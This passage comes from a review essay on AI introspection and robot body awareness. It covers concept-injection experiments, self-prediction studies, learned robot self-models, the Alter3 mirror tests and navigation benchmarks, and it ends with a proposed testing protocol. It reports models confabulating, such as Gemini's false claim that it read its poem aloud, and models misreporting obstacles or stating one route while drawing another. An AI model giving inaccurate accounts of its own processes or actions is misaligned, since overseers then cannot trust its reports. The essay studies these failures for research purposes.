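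A second experiment is closer to the sense of agency. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't belong, and when he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that preceded the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered to match. A robot's model could similarly compare the movements it had planned with the ones that followed, but only if it controlled the robot.

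In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the position, so they did not have to interpret free-form answers. Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. Three open models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families averaged 54, 44 and 66 per cent correct. The conditions were favourable, because the tests used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The LLaMA model also reported a position in 37 per cent of trials with no injection.

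When Zou and colleagues redirected a few of the models' components from one position to another, the answer often moved to the new position, which is good evidence of grounding. Critics they cite respond that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. A car's warning light also detects faults inside the car, but few people would say the car is introspecting. Zou and colleagues, however, count detecting an internal change as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria.

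### Do models know themselves better than others do?

If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should predict them better than another model can. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this on 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical.

For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference directly, as the difference between the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better, using eight different prompts. If the model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's probabilities.

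A simple comparison between models would be misleading, because a model is always more similar to itself than to any other. If a woman predicts her own choices better than a stranger does, it may be because she can look inward or because the stranger has different tastes. Her identical twin would be a fairer comparison. Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison using similar models, including versions with the same design but different random starting values.

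The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task. But their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, at no more than 0.25, and about as strongly with the probabilities of the most similar models. After Song and colleagues adjusted for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. Song and colleagues found the same when models chose the next word in a text, across four sets of 1,000 items that included nonsense and random sequences of words.

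They acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. Binder and colleagues, however, had earlier found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues suspect that differences between the models explain this. Lindsey's result is harder to explain that way, because an injected concept leaves no trace in the text for an outsider to read. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) credit him with demonstrating privileged access, though both had earlier criticised such claims.

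### Ratings and reports that come late in training

A model asked for a number will usually give one, but the number may not measure what the question was about. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi compared models' ratings of their own states with estimates from probes, which they trained to estimate a state such as happiness from a model's activations. They generated 100 conversations with each of eight open models and asked the models to rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9.

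Where ratings and probes were positively and significantly related, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the reading from after it explained 13.6 per cent. The question had shifted the state it was about, and a neutral question about the length of the last response shifted that state just as much. The ratings were also not very specific. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

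The ratings still contained some information, since when Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations towards a state, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Ratings from larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did not match the earlier state any better. The probes may measure the emotion that a model expresses in its text more than any separate internal state.

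A robot's width has a practical advantage over these states, because asking about it doesn't change it. But the lack of specificity could affect reports about bodies too. A model might report a greater width whenever a robot seems larger in any way, such as height, and its answers would then be little help in judging whether the robot fits through a narrow gap.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied when accurate reports emerge during training. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example by picking the washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had randomly chosen preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. The models saw only choices between two options, never a description of the preferences. The researchers then asked the models for the weight given to each attribute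 and compared the answers with the weights that the models' choices implied.

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose as intended well before it could accurately report its preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Meanwhile, the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this move made the preferences available to the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words.

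Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of grounding that didn't require reading the reports. In 32 pairs of models, they estimated which components contributed to the choices and which to the reports. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 would mean they were identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer through a process unconnected to the behaviour it describes. A robot that guesses its width correctly from its prior would be another example.

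The experiment covers simple artificial preferences and small additions to existing models, so the delay may not occur in other settings. But it shows that a model can use information successfully while describing it badly.

### Is a causal link enough?

Comșa and Shanahan propose a less demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links the state to the report. The model doesn't need direct access to its own workings, or any advantage over an outside observer.

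Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the standard with two cases. In one, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

The other case involves temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model can't read this setting directly. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted that the sentence was simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected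 the sentence, which affected the judgement, so the setting was causally linked to the report. Comșa and Shanahan offer these as examples of what could count as introspection, not as a measure of Gemini's accuracy.

A robot that reads its own sensors could meet a similar standard if the "self" is the whole robot, including its wheels, sensors and language model. Its body affects the readings, and the model reasons from the readings to the report. The width of the chassis is then one of the robot's own states, although it is not an internal state of the language model.

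On this generous interpretation, the report "mobile indoor robot" could reasonably count as introspective, since it was correct and probably depended in part on the sensor data. The report "drone" was causally linked to the acceleration readings but was false. The size estimate was inaccurate, and nobody has shown that it depended on the robot's size.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lighter standard is too weak. They reserve the term introspection for a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same or less computation. In their experiments, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. They argue that a model that judges its temperature from the text isn't introspecting if anyone else could do the same. By the same reasoning, a robot's model would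 not be introspecting about its body if it reported on that body no more accurately than another reader of its log could.

This is largely a disagreement about what the word should mean, since both sides accept that a model can sometimes infer its temperature from its text. The stricter standard is also hard to apply to a robot's body. An engineer can copy every reading that reaches the model and give it to another one, which may remove any advantage the first model had. It makes no difference to a warehouse worker judging a narrow gap whether another model could have given the same answer. Privileged access matters more for claims about thoughts or preferences, because there may be no physical measurement to check them against.

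### Small robots and missing bodily signals

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects to talk of body awareness in robots with limited abilities. His blog post *“Body Awareness”?* responds to a news item about giving robots proprioception and does not discuss the Madrid experiment. Harnad accepts that a robot can connect words to things through its senses and actions, but considers this "completely trivial at toy-scale". He calls this connection grounding, which differs from Lindsey's grounding of reports. He thinks body awareness becomes a serious topic only when a robot's abilities are comparable to a person's, and perhaps not even then if biological chemistry such as dopamine is also necessary.

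Harnad also argues that attaching individual words to sensors cannot ground a language model from the top down. In his view, a robot would first have to learn a small set of words through its own senses and actions, and could then learn the rest from verbal definitions. Gemini learned its words from training data before it received any readings from the Mecabot, so the Madrid design is the kind he rejects.

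His point about scale is a useful caution for a result from short drives around one room. But he does not defend the threshold in the post, and it's unclear why a robot would need human-level abilities to register that it has become wider. His objection to top-down grounding bears more on whether the model understands the word "wide" than on whether its reports of width are correct. Its reports could be accurate and track the body even if he is right about meaning.

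*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what these models lack. It distinguishes external embodiment, or interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, or the body's own states and drives. People constantly monitor fatigue, thirst and uncertainty, and these states affect what they attend to, remember and do. According to UCLA Health, the group proposes giving AI systems lasting internal signals for states such as confidence and processing load, and testing whether a system can monitor those signals and remain stable when something disrupts them.

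The Madrid robot had very little of this, and the model received no information about battery charge, motor temperature or wheel effort. Adding a line of text with the battery level would be easy, but it would not satisfy Kadambi and colleagues unless the level also affected what the robot did, for example by making it slow down or turn back.

One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They showed several models a point-light display, a few dots arranged like a person in motion. Some of the models failed to recognise a person, and one described a constellation of stars. In a news item, UCLA Health explains that human perception relies on a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that even newborns, who have little such experience, pass this test. The models' failure may have had more to do with the images in their training data than with the lack of a body.

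None of this determines whether a robot could be conscious. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present their result as a step towards "the future emergence of self-aware machines", but if "self-aware" implies experience, their four scores don't measure it. Comșa and Shanahan separate the reasoning that produces a self-report from any experience that may accompany it, and they presume there is none in the temperature case. Lindsey also sets subjective experience aside. A robot could keep an accurate record of its width, and update it when someone bolts on a tray, without feeling anything. Experience doesn't seem to require such knowledge either, since a newborn baby presumably feels hunger without knowing how long she is.

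## Body knowledge shown in what a robot does

In Madrid, navigation software steered the robot and Gemini only described it, so the robot could find its way around a laboratory even though Gemini's average estimate of the robot's width was off by 41 per cent. A robot can state its width correctly and still choose a gap that is too narrow, or the reverse, so asking for its width and watching it choose between two gaps test different abilities.

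A robot may be able to avoid walls without knowing its width. Suppose an engineer programs the Mecabot Pro to turn away whenever the LiDAR detects something within 40 centimetres of the robot's centre. The corners of the body are just under 40 centimetres from the centre, so the robot never touches a wall. The same rule would also protect a robot half the size, but would keep it out of many gaps it could fit through. If someone bolts a metre-wide tray onto the Mecabot Pro, it will start hitting door frames. Safe driving, like a correct answer, shows that a robot knows its particular body only if the robot's behaviour changes when its body changes.

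The reverse can happen when a language model takes the robot's dimensions from its data sheet. The model may correctly report the robot's width as 581 millimetres and still send the robot into a gap where it gets stuck. The route planner may not use this figure, or the model may misjudge the width of the gap, which the data sheet doesn't give.

### Doorways, dogs and hands

Psychologists have long studied how people use their body size without asking them to state it. In a 1987 experiment, William Warren and Suzanne Whang had small and large adults walk through openings of different widths and recorded when they turned their shoulders. Both groups started turning when the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. At that ratio, a person with 40-centimetre shoulders turns for openings narrower than 52 centimetres, and a person with 50-centimetre shoulders turns for openings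 narrower than 65 centimetres.

Larger people start turning at wider openings, so this behaviour tracks the body in the same sense as a report with a clear slope. People did this without having to give a width in centimetres, and many could not give their shoulder width if asked. When people stood still and judged whether they could walk through without turning, they accepted openings down to about 1.16 times their shoulder width. Even in people, a judgement and a movement can have slightly different limits. The wider margin while walking makes sense because walkers sway.

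Behaviour is the only evidence of what animals know about their bodies. Rita Lenkei and colleagues in Budapest reported in 2020 that dogs took longer to approach and try an opening that was too small for them than one they could fit through. This suggests that the dogs compared the opening with their own size before touching it. However, a dog might simply have learned that small openings are hard to get through. Comparing a large and a small dog at the same opening is more informative, because only their bodies differ.

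People can also move skilfully while giving a distorted account of their own bodies. In 2010, Matthew Longo and Patrick Haggard hid people's hands under a board and asked them to indicate where each knuckle and fingertip was. The resulting maps made the hands much too wide and the fingers too short, though these people could presumably pick up a cup without trouble. But when asked to choose the best match for their hand from a set of distorted pictures, they were roughly right. The size of the error depended on how the researchers asked, so a single kind of question may not be enough to establish what a person or a robot can report.

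### How a robot learns its own shape

To plan a movement, a robot arm needs a self-model, an internal representation that predicts where its parts will be. Engineers usually build one from the design drawings. A robot can also learn one by moving, recording the result and adjusting the model until its predictions match the recordings. Engineers can then test the model on movements that were not used to train it.

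In an early example from 2006, engineers at Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that learned its shape using two tilt sensors. After a first random movement, its software generated 15 models of its body that might explain the readings. It then searched for the movement on which the models' predictions differed most, because that movement would best show which models were wrong. After 16 movements, the robot used the best model to plan how to walk.

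When the robot lost part of a leg, it estimated the remaining length, which was 9.7 centimetres, with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. Two versions of the procedure that used random movements had average errors of 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. The robot had very simple sensors, but it could choose movements that were informative about its body. Gemini received much richer data in Madrid but could not choose movements in this way.

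Later work replaced the list of candidate bodies with neural networks. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) moved a robot arm at random in front of five depth cameras and recorded 7,888 poses over more than 17 hours. They trained a network to estimate how far a point in space would be from the arm's surface for a given set of joint angles. Using these estimates for many points, the planning software can check whether a movement would hit an obstacle before the arm makes it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a person imagining whether they would fit through a narrow passage.

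On the real arm, the model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace. A simulated test of the model had 100 tasks that involved reaching a target without hitting a block. The software produced 95 plans that it predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

They also disconnected a motor in the real arm in one test and attached a plastic stick to the arm in another. The model's predictions no longer matched the camera data, which revealed the change. About 50 new observations were enough to update the model. A learned self-model can therefore adapt to a change in the body, but until the robot observes itself again, the model still describes the old arm, like an outdated design file.

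Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced the equipment to a single ordinary camera. Their model also recovered after they bent part of the arm. However, they measured its accuracy on the real robot as the difference between predicted and actual images, in squared pixels, which is little help to someone who needs to know whether the arm will clear a shelf by a centimetre. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points out that the method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and so tests it with noisy images and cluttered scenes.

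In the more recent paper *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, a humanoid first learned which body in the camera image was its own, then learned a model of the space that body occupied. In 50 attempts to reach a small lamp on a table, the centre of its hand came within an average of 51.3 millimetres of the target. In 44 of those attempts it came within 100 millimetres, which was close enough to switch on the lamp.

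In a harder test, the humanoid had to reach through a round hole 200 millimetres across to the lamp behind it. The robot succeeded in 10 of 14 settings. Its hand is about 115 millimetres wide, which leaves about 40 millimetres on each side if the hand is centred in the hole. This test is closer to the doorway experiment than a question about width is, because the robot has to use the shape of its arm. But every setting used the same arm and hole size, so the success rate can't show how the robot's choices would change with its body.

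### Measuring whether the model is right

An engineer can check a robot's self-model by comparing a position it predicts with the measured one. No LLM judge has to decide whether the answer is plausible for a robot, and every new pose provides another test. The measurement must be independent of the self-model, because a self-model can look convincing and be wrong.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, show that comparing images can fail to reveal errors in a robot's model of its own body. They tested two models of the same simulated arm, which had identical surfaces and differed only in the position and direction of the lines around which the joints turned. One model took these lines from images, and the other took them from measured positions of the end of the arm. Their images matched the real views about equally well, and changing the background from white to black reversed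 which model appeared slightly better. But the first model's average error in predicting the position of the end of the arm was 34.19 millimetres, compared with 2.49 for the second.

Checking each model against its own predictions didn't expose the problem either. When the software searched for joint angles that would reach a target, both models predicted that the arm would end up within about 0.03 millimetres of it. When the simulated arm made those movements, it missed by an average of 7.6 millimetres with the first model and 2.3 millimetres with the second. The steady size estimates in Madrid have a similar weakness.

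On a real six-jointed arm, Chen and Tan's learned model predicted the position of the end of the arm with a median error of 6.4 millimetres. A conventional model, based on the arm's nominal design and then calibrated, had a median error of 11.7 millimetres. But on the 12 targets that the arm could reach with both models, it missed by a median of 6.0 millimetres with the learned model and 4.8 with the conventional one. Chen and Tan used different software to calculate the movements for the two models, which may partly explain the reversal.

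### What a language model can learn from a self-model

The Mecabot in Madrid could not easily have learned any of these self-models. Most of them relied on cameras that viewed the robot from outside, whereas the Mecabot's camera faced away from its body. The Cornell robot used no camera, but it learned from how its body tilted as it moved its legs, and the Mecabot has no legs. A robot can also learn a self-model from IMUs, but *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) notes that an existing IMU-based method needs many of them attached to the robot's parts, and the Mecabot had only one.

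Even if the Mecabot had learned an accurate self-model, Gemini would not automatically have had access to it. A self-model is usually a separate program that outputs positions or distances. An engineer could use it to find the robot's outermost points, calculate the robot's width and pass that number to the language model as text. The language model's report would then be about as accurate as the self-model, and would change after damage once the robot had updated the self-model.

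Chen and colleagues built a simpler link of this kind. Their software calculated which joint angles would best explain the arm's observed shape and compared them with the commanded angles. If one joint consistently failed to match, the software could report a fault such as "the second joint motor is broken." Such a report is useful and well-founded, and it doesn't require a language model.

Giving a language model the raw body data is much less effective than training a system specially for the task. In the humanoid study, the researchers gave several models the robot's joint angles and a scene containing two bodies, then tested whether they could identify the robot's own body. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. With a person and a robot in the scene, GPT-5.5 was right 43 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 63 per cent. With two identical robots, GPT-5.5 scored 62 per cent and Gemini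 59 per cent. The specially trained system was right more than 99 per cent of the time in both settings.

The comparison favours the trained system, since the language models had no practice on the task. Still, the result shows that a robot can have a system that reliably recognises its body even when a strong general-purpose model can't do so from the same kind of data. Questioning the language model would reveal little about what the trained system had learned, and watching the robot reach through the hole would reveal little about what the language model could report.

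### Alter3 in front of a mirror

A language model that controls a robot can test its connection to the robot by giving a command and observing the result. *Minimal Self in Humanoid Robot “Alter3” Driven by Large Language Model* (Yoshida, Baba and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt at this with Alter3, a humanoid at the University of Tokyo with 43 air-powered axes of movement. OpenAI's GPT-4 described a movement in words and then converted the description into code for the robot.

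In the first experiment, Alter3 had a mirror in front of it and a camera on its head. GPT-4 had to determine whether it controlled the robot. It could order a movement, then take a photograph and receive a written description of the picture. Alter3 followed the commands in ten trials and moved at random instead in another ten.

GPT-4 answered correctly in eight of the ten trials in each condition. Guessing would produce at least 16 correct answers out of 20 less than 1 per cent of the time. Unlike the Madrid experiment, this one included a valuable control, the random movements. A model that always claimed the body as its own would have failed all ten of those trials.

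The task was still narrower than recognising oneself in a mirror. The prompt named the robot and mentioned the mirror, so GPT-4 only had to compare commands with pictures. When Yoshida and colleagues left the mirror out of the prompt, GPT-4 took the reflection for another robot that might be programmed to imitate it.

That was a reasonable interpretation, because GPT-4 received a photograph only after a movement had finished. The photograph couldn't show whether the figure in front of Alter3 had moved at the same time or copied the movement a moment later. Yoshida and colleagues accept that Alter3 did not pass the mirror test. They suggest that it may need proprioception and knowledge of its own appearance, neither of which it had.

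### A knife and a rubber hand

The second experiment was inspired by the rubber hand illusion. In the usual version, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling identical strokes on their own hidden hand, and may begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Alter3 has no sense of touch, so Yoshida and colleagues instead showed GPT-4 first-person photographs of a knife pointing at Alter3's hand. They asked it to describe the scene, the position of its body and what it would do. They also rotated the view by 90 degrees, and used pictures of a harmless cleaning tool for comparison.

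GPT-4 chose to pull the hand away from the knife in all five normal-view trials, and to release or pick up the blade in all five rotated-view trials. The robot reached out as if to grasp the cleaning tool. Yet GPT-4 rarely described the hand as its own. In the normal view, it called the hand a prosthetic or mannequin hand in three of the five trials and said the hand might be its own in only one.

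The planned action and the description therefore conflicted within a single experiment. Yoshida and colleagues interpret the withdrawal as a possible sign of a feeling of body ownership, without a matching judgement that the body is its own. They suggest that GPT-4's training may have discouraged it from claiming to have a body.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 learned from its training text that people pull their hands away from knives. The prompt stated that the image showed a first-person view and that the model could move the visible arm, and it asked for emotional expressions. Yoshida and colleagues also think the response was more likely programmed than an unconscious sensation like those of living things.

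The experiment also lacked the conflict that makes the rubber hand illusion informative, because it had no false hand alongside a real one and no touch that matched the camera image. A fairer equivalent would need at least a false arm and some signal from the real one. Neither Alter3 experiment tested size, so GPT-4 could have passed both without any information about the length of the robot's arm.

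### Planning routes for different bodies

Two recent benchmarks test how well vision-language models choose routes for different kinds of body, a task closer to the warehouse worker's problem. In *NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 scenes, models draw a path on a photograph for a person, a legged robot, a wheeled robot or a cyclist. A wheeled robot should take a ramp where a person might take the stairs. A path that perfectly matches an expert's scores 100, and a straight line up the middle of the picture scores 0.

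Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.38, the highest of the eight models, while human experts scored 75.40. Much of the model's difficulty was in finding the destination. When the researchers supplied the start and end points, its score rose to 56.55. Scores differed little between the four bodies, but Windecker and colleagues warn that this may only reflect how weak the models were overall.

In one example, OpenAI's o3 reasoned correctly in words about which path to take to a red car, then drew a line that didn't follow that path. Windecker and colleagues often saw this gap between what o3 stated and what it drew.

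The prompts in *NaviTrace* describe bodies in words and give no measurements, so the benchmark doesn't test knowledge of body size. Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can't determine whether a path suits a robot of particular dimensions. The same limit applies to the scores of later systems on this benchmark, including *CrossTracer* (2026), a system trained to adapt paths to different bodies.

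*CapNav* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does give the dimensions. Each model receives a video tour of a building, a list of its rooms and a profile of the person or robot. The profile describes the humanoid, for example, as 1.5 metres tall, 0.9 metres wide and unable to use stairs. The model must decide whether this body can get from one place to another, and either propose a route or explain what blocks it. People established the right answers by moving a virtual body of the correct size through a three-dimensional scan of the building.

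In November 2025, Su and colleagues tested 13 models. The average overall score was 57.83 per cent for an adult without a disability and 39.12 per cent for the humanoid, the largest gap among the five bodies. Stairs also block the humanoid, so its width may not be the only cause of the drop. The scores also depend on how many tasks each body can complete. The adult can complete every task and the humanoid only 22 per cent, so a model that ignored the body profile and always answered "yes" would get a perfect feasibility score for the adult but only 0.36 out of 1 for the humanoid.

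The results for different obstacles are more informative. All the models did much better with stairs and door sills than with narrow passages or places without enough room to turn. Su and colleagues also examined 1,500 answers for errors:

| Error | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Connecting rooms that aren't adjacent, or using the wrong start or end | 659 |
| Reporting an obstacle that doesn't exist | 418 |
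| Overlooking a limit of size, such as a narrow door | 191 |
| Contradicting the profile of the person or robot | 10 |

The models almost never contradicted the profile, but they often failed to apply its dimensions to the building. The figure in the third row may look small because narrow passages and lack of turning space affected at most about a fifth of the tasks. If the sample was typical, only about 300 of the 1,500 answers involved such an obstacle.

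This resembles the robot that recites its data sheet and gets stuck, but here the model may have misjudged the passage rather than the robot's body. It had the humanoid's width as a number but had to estimate the width of each passage from video, so it could have used the robot's width correctly and still made a wrong decision. The task is also hard for people. Four participants averaged about 61 per cent overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67. Newer models may be better at both estimating the passage's width and using the robot's.

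Additional training helped only partly. Su and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on an enlarged set of tasks, and its overall score rose from 45.26 to 55.18 per cent. Its explanations mentioned dimensions more often but were correct less often, and it frequently rejected narrow passages the robot could have used. A robot with this planner would get stuck less often but, like the one with the fixed 40-centimetre margin, would turn back from doors it could get through.

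## How to test a robot's report of its own body

A robot that turns back from a door it could get through may be overestimating its own width, underestimating the door's, or leaving too large a safety margin. Telling these apart takes several measurements. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines them for a robot's report of its own body, so the design below is a proposal. Some of its controls come from research on other kinds of self-report, and the rest are new. A laboratory could run it with a few wheeled robots, one set of sensors, a tape measure and access to a multimodal model.

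The closest published guidance is about reports of inner states. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) proposes training models on questions about themselves with known answers, such as which kinds of input they accept, then testing them on types of question left out of the training. If the models did well, researchers could have some confidence in answers they can't check, such as those about pain or desire. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends weighing self-reports alongside other indicators. A robot's report of its width is much easier to test because anyone can check it with a tape measure.

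### One claim at a time

A laboratory should decide which claim it is testing before the robot's first drive, because a control that can refute one claim may be irrelevant to another. For example, a second robot of a different size is essential for testing whether reports track the robot's body, but it doesn't help test whether one robot's report is accurate.

| Claim | What to measure | Main control |
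|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Difference between reported and real size | A fixed guess made without sensor data |
| Tracking | Slope of reported size on real size | The same robot with an altered body |
| Privileged access | The model's advantage over other readers of its log | A closely related model with the same log |
| Practical use | Choices between gaps, or success in physical tasks | The same model without the body information |

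A test for privileged access should use a close relative as the other model, as Song and colleagues did. They also left out questions that nearly all the models answered alike, because such questions can't show whether a model has better information about itself than its relatives have. This reduced 1,048 sentence pairs to 294. A robotics laboratory could leave out questions such as whether the robot is smaller than a bus. A model that steers the robot is more likely to have an advantage than one that only reads a log, because it may have information about its intended movements that the log lacks.

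In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come close to the control for practical use. They gave a vision-language model an explicit, revisable record of how a particular robot's movements and working parts produce effects. The record was first built from one recorded movement unrelated to the task. Across 32 trials on four real-robot tasks, completion was 75 per cent with this system and 25 per cent with the ordinary one. The model's weights stayed the same, so extra training can't explain the gain. A useful further control would be to supply another robot's record. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from better-organised instructions rather than from information about the robot's own body.

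The physical tasks should include pushing or reaching as well as driving through gaps. *HumanCLAW* attributes 81 per cent of failures in handling tasks to poor body awareness, compared with 34 per cent of navigation failures. The laboratory should also ask the robot for its width and its choice of gap in separate conversations. Atkinson and colleagues separated choices from reports in this way so that their models could not infer their reports from choices they had just made.

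### Bodies that differ in known ways

Six bodies are enough for a first test. Four are different wheeled platforms, and the other two are altered versions of one of these, one with an added mast and one with a shell widened with foam board. The altered versions matter most, because a model's training data can't include the dimensions of a robot that was altered after the model was trained.

The team should choose the mast's height and the shell's width at random, from a range that includes odd proportions, because common sense would help a model guess the dimensions of an ordinary robot. Atkinson and colleagues generated their characters' preferences at random for the same reason. Even before training, their models with more than 0.6 billion parameters described their own choices better than chance, and the researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions.

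All six bodies should carry the same sensors: wheel encoders, an IMU that also measures turning, a LiDAR, a camera, and contact switches along the sides. The laboratory should then write down what these sensors could reveal about each body.

| Change | Correct effect on the report | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Different platform | Any dimension may change | Wheel speeds in turns, camera height, LiDAR distance when a side touches a wall |
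| Mast with the camera on top | Greater height | Photographs from a higher viewpoint |
| Mast with the camera left on the chassis | Greater height | None, unless the mast appears in a photograph or hits something |
| Wider shell | Greater width | LiDAR distance when a side touches a wall |
| New paint | No change | None needed |

If no sensor registers the mast, a model that leaves it out has not misinterpreted its data. The shell is a harder test than a new platform because it does not move the wheels, so a model that correctly calculates the distance between them would still miss the shell.

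Painting the robot lets the team measure how much its report changes when its size does not. If paint moved the reported width by ten centimetres, the same change after fitting the shell would be weak evidence that the robot had registered the shell. *ENACT* (2025), which tests how well models understand interactions from a robot's viewpoint, includes a similar control. It gave a simulated robot a white surface, random colours that changed in every frame, or a human-like skin tone. The differences in GPT-5 mini's performance were below 0.05 and not statistically significant.

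An engineer should also write a short program that calculates the robot's size from each log, to show how much information the log contains for someone who knows the method. Several people from outside the project should estimate the sizes from the same logs and photographs. Their estimates should be used for comparison, not as a pass mark, because people are slow at reading long tables of numbers and a model may do better.

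### The drive and the question

Each run should be a new drive on a new route, starting with an empty memory. Ten replays of one recording would only show how much the model's answers vary when the data stay the same. The route should include turns, doorways, familiar furniture and a slow contact with a wall on each side, so that the model can infer the robot's width from the LiDAR readings. The model needs distances to the nearest centimetre, and the prompt must state where they are measured from.

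A second set of drives should leave out the wall contacts. The logs then contain much weaker evidence about width, and none about the shell unless it appears in a photograph. The best answer is a wide range or "I cannot tell".

At the end of each run, the researchers ask the model for the robot's height, length and width in three labelled fields. The prompt defines width as the greatest distance from side to side when the camera faces forward, which avoids confusion on a robot that can drive in any direction. If the researchers also want answers during the drive, they should ask in a copy of the conversation so that the model can't repeat its last estimate. Martorell and Bianchi asked their models for a rating at every turn but kept each question and answer out of the continuing conversation.

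The prompt should allow "I cannot tell" for each dimension. The researchers then require a best guess in a separate conversation with the same log, to check whether the refusals made sense. Suppose a model declines to give a width in 20 of 60 runs. If its required guesses in those 20 runs are off by 25 centimetres on average, and its answers in the other 40 are off by only 8 centimetres, it mostly declined when its evidence was poor. If the average error is 15 centimetres in both groups, the refusals had little to do with the evidence.

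For each dimension, the model should also give a range that it considers 90 per cent likely to contain the real value. Over many runs, about 90 per cent of these ranges should do so. This share is called coverage. However, a model could get perfect coverage by always answering "between one centimetre and ten metres", so the score has to penalise wide ranges too. A standard way to do this for a 90 per cent range is the interval score:

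score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the range misses the real value

Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero if the range contains the real value. For a robot 80 centimetres wide, a range of 30 to 90 centimetres scores 60. A range of 38 to 62 centimetres is narrower but misses the real value by 18, so it scores 24 + (20 × 18) = 384.

### Checking the prompt, the log and the model

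Before looking at any other result, the team should check what the model answers without sensor data. The model receives the full prompt, which names every sensor but marks every reading as missing. Its answers reflect its prior and any hints in the prompt, and they serve as the baseline for all other runs.

Sample replies in the prompt need a similar check. Researchers can run the same logs with a sample reply for a small robot, with one for a large robot, and with no sample, only a description of the format. Suppose the average reported width is 0.45 metres with a sample width of 0.2 metres, and 0.60 metres with a sample width of 1.2 metres. Each extra metre in the sample then adds 15 centimetres to the report, and the main runs should use the prompt without a sample.

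The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* suggests asking leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?" A robot could be asked "You're wider than 60 centimetres, right?" and "You're narrower than 60 centimetres, right?" A model that agrees with both is being led by the wording. The paper also recommends follow-ups such as "How do you know that?" If the robot's model cites a photograph of a doorway, researchers can check that reply by removing the photograph, running the log again and seeing whether the estimate changes.

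Swapping the logs of two robots tests whether something other than the log determines the model's report. The team gives the model the large robot's log with the small robot's running summary, and counts how many observations it takes for the report to change. If the report never changes, the model is relying on the summary over the log. The swap is more informative when the model steers the robot, because it could then notice that the movements no longer match its commands. The two robots should look the same. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* used two robots with identical bodies to rule out that its system recognised its own body by appearance.

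The researchers should also ask about each log in the third person: "A machine recorded these data. How wide is it?" Martorell and Bianchi made a similar change and found that models' ratings changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. If a robot's width estimates were the same in both wordings, there would be no reason to think that the model used a special kind of knowledge to answer in the first person. Identical answers would not be a defect, since the machine's size is the same in either case. If the first-person answers were worse, the cause might be training that discourages a model from claiming a body.

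Testers should also give the same logs to other, unrelated models. If these models give similar estimates that don't vary with the body, they may share a prior about typical robots. If one model does much better than the rest, it may be better at geometry, so testers still need to compare it with closely related models before calling its advantage privileged access.

### Removing inputs together

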